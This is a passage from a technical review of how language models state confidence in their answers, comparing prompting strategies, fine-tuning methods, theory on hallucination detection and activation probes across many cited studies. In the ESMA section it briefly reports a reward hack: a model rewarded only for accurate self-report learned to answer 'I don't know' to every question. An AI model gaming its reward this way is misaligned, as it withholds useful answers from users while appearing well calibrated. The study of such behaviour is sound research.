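Real prompts can depart from this. Under one prompt, $g_p$ may be flat over a wide range, so that answers with quite different values of $z$ all get 95%. Another prompt might give those answers different confidence levels, which at best recovers the order of $z$. A prompt that makes the model work through the problem again, or compare rival answers, can change $z$ itself, and may change the answers too. So no theorem rules out a prompt that improves separation, and the argument is a claim about what prompts usually do.

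### Five models and five kinds of prompt

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 for answers and confidence percentages on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, dates, object counting, law and business ethics. These models are now several generations old, but few later studies compare as many prompts on both measures.

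With the plain prompt, most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and average AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4. GPT-4's AUROC varied widely by task, from 0.520 on object counting to 0.810 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Xiong and colleagues then compared the plain prompt with four others. In the first, they asked the model to reason step by step before answering. In the second, they asked for its confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplied the results. In the third, they asked for several guesses with a probability for each, the design Tian and colleagues had introduced. In the fourth, which they called self-probing, they showed the model its answer in a fresh conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct. For GPT-3.5, the averages over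 five of the datasets were as follows.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.7% | 0.414 | 0.576 |
| Reasoning first | 66.8% | 0.244 | 0.554 |
| Confidence in each step | 63.9% | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| Several guesses | 45.3% | 0.178 | 0.652 |

(The plain prompt's AUROC on date questions is 0.65 in one of their tables and 0.57 in another. With the lower value, the plain average would be 0.560.)

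Having the model reason before answering cut ECE by 17 points, but it also raised accuracy by 16. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so average confidence must have stayed at about 91% or 92%. The prompt improved calibration mainly by making the answers more accurate, and AUROC fell slightly.

GPT-4's results on GSM8K are the extreme case. With the reasoning prompt, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its ECE was therefore 0.064, compared with 0.310 for the plain prompt. But because every answer had the same confidence, AUROC fell to 0.5 from 0.81, the highest that any of the five models reached with the plain prompt. A developer who chose between the two prompts by ECE would have lost that separation. The reasoning prompt may still be the right choice, since it leaves far fewer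 errors, but its confidence scores can't help to find them.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower ECE of their prompts on GPT-3.5 largely to higher accuracy. That explanation fits the two reasoning prompts but not the request for several guesses, which lowered accuracy by five points and still more than halved ECE. Average confidence must have dropped from about 92% to about 63%. AUROC also rose by nearly eight points, so this prompt changed the order of the confidence scores as well as their level. The improvement was uneven. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 on business ethics and from 0.50 to 0.59 on law, but fell from 0.65 to 0.59 on GSM8K.

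The several-guesses prompt did best on GPT-3.5, while self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. No prompt was consistently best across models and datasets, and average AUROC stayed much closer to 0.5 than to 1. On GPT-3.5, sampling five answers and measuring their agreement improved separation more than any of these prompts, but it required more computation.

They also tried the most direct version of the "be cautious" instruction, beginning ChatGPT's reasoning prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". The role barely changed even the level of confidence, with an ECE of 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one. AUROC was 0.568 for the confident role and 0.595 for the cautious one.

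One reason the prompts didn't help more may be that the models had little information about which of their answers were right. To check, Xiong and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with scores computed from its token probabilities, which they call white-box because they require more than the model's text. They summarize the AUROCs as 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for the token scores, and describe the gap as narrow. But chance is 0.5, so the token scores were nearly five times as far above it. The token probabilities contained some usable information that the stated confidence didn't, though even their AUROC was poor.

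### Saturation

When nearly all stated confidences are the same high value, the confidence scores are saturated, and the ties limit how well they can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and gives the same top confidence to 91.7% of all its answers. Even if the remaining 8.3% are all wrong, they make up only 28% of the errors. The other 72% of errors tie with all the right answers, so AUROC can't exceed $0.28 + 0.72/2 = 0.64$.

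In a preregistered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and told them to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. On average, the models stated 95% or more on 91.7% of their answers. Two models never stated less than 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and most of the separation between right and wrong answers came from the small minority of answers with stated confidence below 95%.

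Cacioli calls this a failure of validity rather than calibration, because rescaling the scores cannot restore differences that the model never expressed. A prompt that only lowers the whole cluster of scores cannot restore them either. A prompt that made the model use more of the scale could do better, but Cacioli tested only a minimal request for a number and one alternative, and he explicitly leaves open whether richer prompts would help. Why models saturate is a question about their internals.

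The alternative prompt asked the models to place their confidence in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This removed most of the saturation, but five of the seven models went from answering well over half of the questions correctly with the percentage prompt to answering only 0.2% to 4.2% correctly. The instruction referred to "the answer above" and forbade reasoning, so the models may have classified their confidence without answering the question. A confidence prompt can therefore interfere with the task, and an AUROC measured afterwards is computed on a different set of answers.

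Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how stable a model's stated confidence is when the confidence question changes. Changing the numerical scale or a few words left the scores relatively stable. Switching to verbal expressions of confidence changed them more, and models of 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most difficulty. This suggests that trying near-synonyms of "how confident are you?" is unlikely to produce a very different ranking.

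### Medical images, eight models

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with several of the same prompts. They gave questions about medical scans to eight open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models came from three families and ranged from 2 to 38 billion parameters. One prompt simply asked for a percentage. The others asked the model to reason first, warned it that confident wrong answers would be punished, asked for three guesses, or offered phrases such as "highly likely" in place of numbers. The table gives averages over the eight models.

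| Prompt | ECE, yes/no questions | AUROC, yes/no questions | ECE, open questions | AUROC, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.209 | 0.580 | 0.422 | 0.629 |
| Reasoning first | 0.262 | 0.615 | 0.405 | 0.666 |
| Warning of punishment | 0.213 | 0.583 | 0.437 | 0.612 |
| Three guesses | 0.276 | 0.481 | 0.360 | 0.608 |
| Phrases | 0.392 | 0.506 | 0.464 | 0.629 |

Another prompt used a separate query to ask about the answer. It isn't in the table because, with this prompt, some models got none of the open questions right on some datasets, which leaves AUROC undefined.

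Byun and colleagues conclude that no prompting strategy consistently improves calibration or separation. The warning of punishment tests the argument most directly, since it changes the stakes without giving the model a new way to check its answer, and it left both measures almost unchanged. The result that best matches the predicted pattern came from asking for three guesses on open questions, which improved ECE by six points but lowered AUROC by two. On yes/no questions, where a third guess makes little sense because only two answers exist, the same prompt did worse on both measures, and four of the eight models ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

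Prompting the model to reason first is an exception to the pattern. It raised AUROC by nearly four points on both kinds of question and beat the plain prompt in 12 of the 16 comparisons, though by very little in some. On yes/no questions it also made calibration clearly worse, so it improved the order of confidence somewhat but damaged the level. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, where it improved ECE but not AUROC.

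The effect of a prompt also varies by model, which averages hide. For the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3, asking for three guesses on open questions cut ECE from 0.353 to 0.140 and raised AUROC from 0.614 to 0.742. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the same prompt improved ECE slightly, from 0.321 to 0.295, but AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.533. Testing the prompt only on InternVL3 would have missed this drop, and so would measuring only ECE on Qwen3-VL.

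### How much of the gain a simple correction can supply

If a prompt mostly changes the level of confidence, other methods should easily give the same benefit. Byun and colleagues tested this with Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to the observed chance of being right. For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes/no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The best prompt for open questions, which asked for three guesses, lowered ECE only to 0.356. Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged because the fitted curve is strictly increasing.

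*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the same contrast with isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that may merge neighbouring confidence values but never reverses them. The correction reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The models' AUROC had been between 0.53 and 0.60, and correcting the level did not address that weakness. A prompt needs no graded answers, but a developer who has them can correct the level without a new prompt, and needs a better one only if it improves the order.

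These corrections also help in judging reports that give only Brier scores, such as those on few-shot prompts, which include a few examples before the question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, without showing them any particular answer. They compared each prediction with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. Few-shot examples improved the Brier score on GSM8K but not consistently on TriviaQA.

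The gain on GSM8K is weak evidence of better separation. All three models solve between 93% and 96% of those problems, so a prompt could improve the score just by moving predictions closer to 95%. TriviaQA, where accuracy is between 49% and 65%, leaves much more room to tell easy questions from hard ones, but the examples were unreliable there. Even on TriviaQA, correcting the level of the stated predictions with isotonic regression alone cut their Brier score by about 32% for each model, so a prompt could produce an improvement of that size without ordering the questions any better. And because the predictions concern questions, even a real improvement in order might not help to decide which of two answers to the same question to trust.

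### A prompt that made a useless score informative

The clearest counterexample comes from *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave small microscope images of bowel tissue to MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model from Google, and asked it to classify each image as one of nine tissue types and state its confidence. They wanted to know whether they could use the confidence to decide which images to send to a specialist. The main set had 10,004 images, and a second set of 7,180 came from other patients.

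The researchers had chosen the prompt for the quality of the answers it produced, without looking at confidence. Under that prompt, MedGemma gave the same confidence to 96% of the images. Its accuracy was 41% on the main set and 35% on the second, and its AUROC was 0.499 and 0.528, respectively. Gemma 3, the general model from which Google made MedGemma, reached AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.709 with the same prompt, so the wording alone didn't cause the failure.

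Sinhal and colleagues then tried variants of the prompt on 1,800 images from each set, weighting the results to represent the full sets. Telling the model to lower its confidence when an image was ambiguous changed its average confidence from 0.952 to 0.951. Another variant listed the tissue types in alphabetical order, required step-by-step reasoning and gave rules for telling similar tissues apart. It had an AUROC of 0.612 on the main set and 0.645 on the second, with margins of error of less than two points. The other variants had AUROCs between 0.488 and 0.521. The restructured prompt reached 0.620 on a different sample of images, so its result did not depend on the first sample.

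This rules out any strong form of the argument. With the same images and model weights, changing the prompt's text turned a score that didn't rank answers at all into one that ranked them moderately well. In terms of the simple model, the new prompt may have separated values that had been tied, or the added reasoning may have given the model better evidence to report. We can't tell which from this study, because the prompt changed several things at once.

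The restructured prompt was also the least accurate variant, at about 27% on both sets. Whether its better ranking makes up for that depends on how the hospital would use the model. Sinhal and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy on the images it keeps as the share sent to a specialist rises from none to nearly all. On the main set this average was about 39% for both prompts, so the better ranking only offset the lower accuracy. On the second set it was about 42% for the restructured prompt and 37% for the original, but neither prompt is good enough for clinical use.

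No one could have predicted which variant would work, and finding it required graded images. Four paraphrases that changed only the wording of the original instructions had AUROCs from 0.397 to 0.573, some of them clearly worse than chance. The explicit request for humility had no effect, though it seemed the natural remedy. The variant that worked had been written to improve the answers, but it made them worse.

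Conversation can also reorder confidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.564 on the first answer to 0.729 after a user had tried to persuade the model. The same message reduced the AUROC of token probability from about 0.85 to 0.630. These are large changes in order from text alone, but they are a weaker counterexample than MedGemma's because a user who argues about a particular question may supply evidence about it, which a general instruction about confidence can't do.

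The experiments support the argument best for instructions about how confident to sound. The cautious role, the threat of punishment and the request to allow for ambiguity did not improve separation much, and often did not change the level of confidence either. The "very cautious" prompt that helped GPT-3.5 count objects is an exception. Prompts that give the model more to do, such as reasoning, offering several guesses or applying explicit rules, sometimes improve the order by several points of AUROC and sometimes worsen it on another model or kind of question. The effect of prompting on separation is therefore usually small and hard to predict.

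## The case for training the model on its own answers

Researchers who favor training argue that a model has to learn which of its answers tend to be wrong from a record of its own answers, and that this learning requires changing its weights.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, gave a reason to doubt the confidence of a model that hasn't been trained to judge its own answers. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would be poorly calibrated. A writer's confidence also reflects what that writer knew, which is a poor guide to what a model trained on the text will get wrong.

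### From answers to a training target

The model first answers each question in a training set one or more times. A person or a program then grades the answers against a key or, if there is no key, can measure how often repeated answers agree. The target for the model's confidence is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or the rate of agreement, such as 0.8 when eight of ten answers agree. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to move its reported confidence toward these targets.

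Targets of 0 and 1 can still produce intermediate confidence scores. Suppose the model can't distinguish among a group of questions and reports the same confidence $c$ on all of them, and that a share $\eta$ of its answers to them are right. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for yes/no targets, the average loss on the group is

$$-\eta \log c - (1-\eta)\log(1-c),$$

which is smallest at $c = \eta$. The zeros and ones average out to the group's accuracy.

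A model that couldn't tell any of its answers apart would minimize its loss by always reporting its overall accuracy. To lower the loss further, it has to give different confidence to groups of answers that differ in accuracy. Training on this loss therefore rewards better separation, though nothing guarantees that the separation will hold on new questions. If the model bases its stated confidence on some internal summary, an instruction to be cautious mostly changes how it converts that summary into a confidence, while training can also change the summary.

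### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues used Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. All six models are now several generations old. The roughly 20,000 training questions came from 16 benchmarks. The main test was MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. GPT-3.5 graded the open-ended answers. On five subjects, its estimates of accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, so the labels contained some noise.

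The comparison covers three methods, which differ in how much of the model training can change. The first is a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's last layer. The second adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. The same small network reads the last layer, but training can also change that layer's contents. The third method, LoRA + Prompt, drops the extra network and trains the model's own P(True) verdicts to match the grades. The adapted copy only judges answers, and the original model still produces them, so accuracy doesn't change.

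On multiple-choice questions, even the probe beat the untrained baselines. On open-ended questions, the probe was not enough, and good performance required both LoRA and the prompt. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the baselines and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Kapoor and colleagues also tried P(True) and stated confidence on untrained models, including the newer Llama 3. Neither method, on any of these models, separated right from wrong open-ended answers as well as their weakest fine-tuned model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

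The same experiments also contain evidence against the need for training. On MMLU, the stated confidence of untrained models had about the same AUROC as the weaker trained methods, so only the strongest form of training clearly improved separation. The main fault of the untrained models' stated confidence was poor calibration, which remained even after temperature scaling. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones very weakly.

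The training included a penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions of the answer text close to the original model's. Adding this penalty improved calibration much more than separation. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. A developer who tuned the training by ECE could therefore mistake better calibration for better separation, as could one who chose prompts by ECE.

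A test on 62 easy programming problems gave nearly the reverse result. The training data contained no programming, yet LoRA + Prompt raised AUROC over untrained P(True) from 0.662 to 0.851 for Mistral 7B and from 0.471 to 0.702 for its chat version. The chat version's ECE got slightly worse, rising from 0.527 to 0.561. The two models solved only 17 and 13 of the problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gains are large. A similar gain for Llama 2 7B means very little because that model solved only two problems.

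### Judging the question or judging the answer

A trained model could separate right answers from wrong ones in two ways. It could learn that it often fails on certain kinds of questions, such as organic chemistry, or it could learn to check whether a particular answer fits the question. Only the second skill helps it choose between two answers to the same question.

To measure how much recognizing hard questions contributes, Kapoor and colleagues kept the correctness labels in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect options, so that only the question could predict the label. A model trained this way did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the original answers. Recognizing hard questions therefore accounts for much of the separation, but not all of it.

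Two other results suggest that the training teaches something more general than self-knowledge. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text produced by a different model, predicted correctness about as well as the probe on the model's own activations. And Mistral 7B, once trained, judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. If training mainly gave a model access to private information about its own uncertainty, other models should have done worse at judging its answers. A developer can therefore train an open model to judge the answers of a closed one.

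### A loss for the written number

LoRA + Prompt produces a probability that a developer reads from the model's outputs, but users usually see a number the model writes. Ordinary text training is poorly suited to such numbers. If the target is "95", it penalizes "90" and "10" without regard to how close each one is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replaced it with a loss that takes the distance into account. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model writes the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their tokenized Brier loss is

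$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. If the answer has probability $\eta$ of being right, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}-\eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)\right].$$

The term $\eta(1-\eta)$ is the same for every number, so the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to $\eta$. On a percentage scale, an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right should get "67". The method needs only one graded answer per question because it averages across similar questions.

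Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA. The table averages results over held-out HotpotQA questions and four other test sets. For the prompt baseline, they asked for several guesses with confidences, repeated the request three times and averaged the confidences.

| Model | AUROC, plain | AUROC, repeated guesses | AUROC, ConfTuner | ECE, plain | ECE, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
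| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.674 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.686 | 0.378 | 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.681 | 0.439 | 0.188 |

ConfTuner improved both measures on average for every model, while the prompt baseline improved AUROC for only one. The gains varied by test set. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.503 to 0.701 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, but only from 0.543 to 0.574 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy also changed by up to about six points in either direction, so some of the differences in AUROC may come from changes in the models' answers.

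Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a linear classifier on Llama's frozen activations. When it started from the model's own output layer, it reached an average AUROC of 0.656. That gain was more than three quarters of ConfTuner's, so the gap between a probe and fine-tuning was narrow here. When the fine-tuned model stated its confidence before answering, its AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.595 for the untrained model in the same order. Much of the gain was therefore available before there was an answer to judge, as in the swapped-answer test. The comparison is imperfect because the training had put the answer first.

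The training transferred less well to a much stronger model. The fine-tuned Llama judged GPT-4o's answers with an average AUROC of 0.628, against 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Most of the difference came from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. On the other four test sets, the gain was less than two points.

### Rewarding a match between knowledge and self-report

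*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) presents ESMA, which also uses graded answers but doesn't compute gradients. In each round, it creates many slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to the weights. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point if its answer is right and another if its yes or no matches that result. The weights then move toward those of the copies that scored well.

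Giving the model a point for each right answer prevents a form of cheating. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match between confidence and correctness, a model learned to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question, so it could easily report, correctly, that it didn't know.

They also trained the same Qwen2.5 models with Kapoor and colleagues' method. The AUROCs below use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the confidence score.

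| Model size | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, Kapoor and colleagues | AUROC, ESMA | ECE, untrained | ECE, Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.804 | 0.078 |
| 3 billion | 0.601 | 0.640 | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.021 |
| 7 billion | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.747 | 0.610 | 0.037 |

The older method removed almost all of the calibration error but raised AUROC by only three or four points. Like many prompts, training on graded answers can therefore improve calibration while doing little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The rerun may understate what the method can do, because Kapoor and colleagues designed it to judge a given answer, and ESMA's confidence question doesn't show the model its answer.

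ESMA's gains also need careful interpretation because its reward includes accuracy, which rose from 36% to 51% on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 50% to 61% on the largest. The AUROCs before and after training therefore describe different sets of right and wrong answers. The comparison is cleanest for the smallest model, whose accuracy changed by only one point while its AUROC rose by eight. On that model, ESMA also beat supervised fine-tuning and two reinforcement learning methods on the study's main measure, $d'$, which compares how often the model outputs "yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate.

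To test whether the model relied on familiar wording from its original training, the researchers taught it half of a set of questions about invented events and then ran ESMA only on ordinary trivia. On the invented events, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity from the original training can't explain this rise, because the model couldn't have seen the events before the experiment, but familiarity gained during the experiment still might. Accuracy was about 50%, which suggests that the test included both halves, and the half the model had studied would look more familiar than the rest.

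### Agreement as the target

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, built their targets from repeated samples. They had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each question ten times, then recorded the most frequent answer and the share $s$ of samples that agreed with it. They replaced each share with $a(s)$, the accuracy of all answers in the same dataset with that level of agreement, because the shares usually overestimate accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement of eight out of ten might become a target of 0.35. Finally, they added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction.

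Each training example paired a question with a sentence that gave the most frequent answer and the target confidence. There were 2,000 examples each for MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and 800 for TriviaQA. Once trained, the model states its confidence in a single response, so only training requires repeated sampling.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the first three rows below show tests on new questions from the dataset used in training. The last three show a model trained on all three datasets and tested on common misconceptions, medicine and law.

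| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the model became better at ranking its answers without getting more of them right. This makes the evidence for better separation stronger than in studies where training also changes the answers. The gains were smaller in new domains, at four to six points. On TruthfulQA, separation improved but calibration got worse. Llama 3.1 70B showed broadly similar results.

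The first three rows come from unusual selections of questions. GPT-4.1-mini gives the same answer ten times out of ten on so many questions that Steyvers and colleagues removed many of them from the training and test sets to even out the levels of agreement. The remaining questions are much harder than the full benchmarks. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K only if its accuracy is 25% or lower, and many models solve more than 90% of the problems on that benchmark. Training helped on questions where the model's answers vary, but these results don't show the model's AUROC on the full benchmarks. TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA, which the researchers used in full, are a better guide to that.

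A second task tested whether training had given the model a general sense of its own reliability. The model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on single-question confidence didn't reliably improve these choices, and training on the choices didn't improve single-question confidence. If both tasks drew on one internal estimate of confidence, improving that estimate should have helped with both. Instead, the training seems to have taught a separate skill for each task.

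After training on both tasks together, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for single-question confidence in the new domains was about three points higher than after training on that task alone. Llama's single-question confidence improved by a similar amount, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

### Consistency targets versus correctness labels

An ablation by Steyvers and colleagues provides evidence on whether training needs correctness labels. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement shares $s$, without using an answer key, and compared it with the version trained on $a(s)$.

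| Test | AUROC, agreement only | AUROC, corrected with labels | ECE, agreement only | ECE, corrected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The model trained on agreement alone separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the model trained with correctness labels. Across all comparisons, the labels changed AUROC by only −0.01 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.01) but reduced ECE by 0.27. In this method, the labels mainly corrected the level of confidence.

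The design made this result likely. Training used the labels only as averages, one for each level of agreement in a dataset. If accuracy rises with agreement, $a(s)$ increases with $s$, so both sets of targets rank the training questions in the same order. The ablation shows that a model can learn a useful ranking without an answer key. Whether individual grades would add anything remains untested, because no version of the training used them.

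Grading answers individually could matter most for errors that the model repeats in every sample. If targets are based on agreement between samples, these errors get the same target as right answers that the model repeats every time, and correcting the level of the targets can't separate the two. ConfTuner's loss would give the wrong answers a target of 0 and the right ones a target of 1, so the model could learn to rank them differently if anything in its activations distinguishes them.

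Agreement among a model's answers can be a weak guide to whether they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.31 between agreement and correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions the differences could easily be due to chance. Training a model to reproduce its own agreement on such questions would teach it little about which of its answers are right.

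The ConfTuner experiments come closest to comparing the two kinds of target directly. Li and colleagues also trained their three models with SaySelf, an earlier method that derives targets from agreement among 100 samples per question. Average AUROC was 0.592 with SaySelf and 0.674 with ConfTuner for Llama, 0.619 and 0.686 for Qwen, and 0.574 and 0.681 for Ministral. These results favor individual grades, but they weren't a fair test of agreement targets, because the researchers reused SaySelf's published training data, whose targets apparently didn't describe how consistently these three models answered.

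Confidence targets have to include low values, whatever their source. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B and set each question's target by how many were right. Following a preregistered rule, Cacioli then kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't train on false statements. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with targets close to 95%. Training on them lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509, because a model can fit such data by always writing 95%.

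After this failure, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from matching each target to its question. The fine-tuned model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and was right on 22% of the former and 77% of the latter. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, perhaps because the model had trained on its own wrong answers. This result is exploratory and comes from one small model, but the contrast with the first attempt shows how much the training depended on examples of wrong answers.

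### Why labeled errors might matter in principle

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector could learn from true statements alone. Their mathematical model has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector doesn't know which world is the actual one. It sees an endless stream of true statements that eventually includes every true statement, and it can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each statement in the stream, it guesses whether all the language model's possible outputs are true. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

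Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed in every case if and only if it's possible to identify the actual world from true statements alone. Earlier work on learning languages from examples had shown that this is impossible for most collections of worlds.

The difficulty appears in a small example where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first $n$ are, for some unknown $n$. The language model produces all of them. If the detector receives only statement 1, over and over, it must eventually report that the model makes errors, since statement 1 may be the only true one. If statement 2 then appears and repeats, the detector must report errors again, in case only the first two are true. If the stream continues this way forever, every statement is true and the model never errs, yet the detector keeps reporting that it does.

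Labeled errors remove the difficulty if the stream contains every statement, each marked true or false. The detector classifies the model as error-free at first, and changes its answer when the stream reaches a false statement that the model would produce. If such a statement exists, it will eventually appear and the detector will be right from then on, and if none exists, the detector was right from the start. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable collection of worlds.

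The theorem applies only loosely to confidence scores. It concerns whether a model ever errs, and real language models are already known to err. Separation requires ranking individual answers by how likely they are to be right, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem's detector also has unlimited time and eventually sees a label for every possible statement, whereas Kapoor and colleagues used at most 20,000 graded answers and had to generalize from them to new questions.

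The theorem also doesn't rule out training on agreement among a model's samples. When two samples contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so sampling can reveal errors without an answer key. The theorem's narrower implication here is that true statements alone may never be enough to learn to tell true from false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether it can still succeed when some labels are wrong.

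## Whether the model knows more about its errors than it says

Training on graded answers could improve separation by bringing out information that the model already computes but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. It could also teach the model something that only the grades reveal, such as which kinds of question it tends to fail. A prompt contains no grades, so it can only bring out what is already there. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of this unstated information a model has. A better question or a little training might bring it out if there is plenty, but if there is none, no wording can help and light training has almost nothing to work with.

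The usual test is to train a probe on the model's activations and compare its AUROC with that of the model's stated confidence. A higher AUROC for the probe means the activations contain information about errors that the stated numbers lack. Probes need access to activations, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, which are weaker than the leading proprietary ones.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

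*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports one of the broadest comparisons between linear probes and stated confidence. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual test sets, ten times per question. The researchers trained a probe for each model on TriviaQA questions alone, using the activations at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Each probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on all four sets, including the three it wasn't trained on. Sarfati and colleagues made the same comparison for models that forecast news events.

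| Model | Task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions (facts about people, places and things) | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-Open (questions from Google searches) | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU (probe trained on MMLU) | 0.729 | 0.857 |
| Ministral 3 8B | SimpleQA | 0.531 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasts | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasts | 0.669 | 0.768 |
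| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Forecasts | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In six of the seven rows, the probe leads by 9 to 13 points. The exception is Eternis-Forecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained further to forecast. That training may have brought its stated confidence up to the level of the probe, but it also differs from the GLM models in other ways. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar probe leads of 9 to 15 points for open models on factual recall and logical reasoning.

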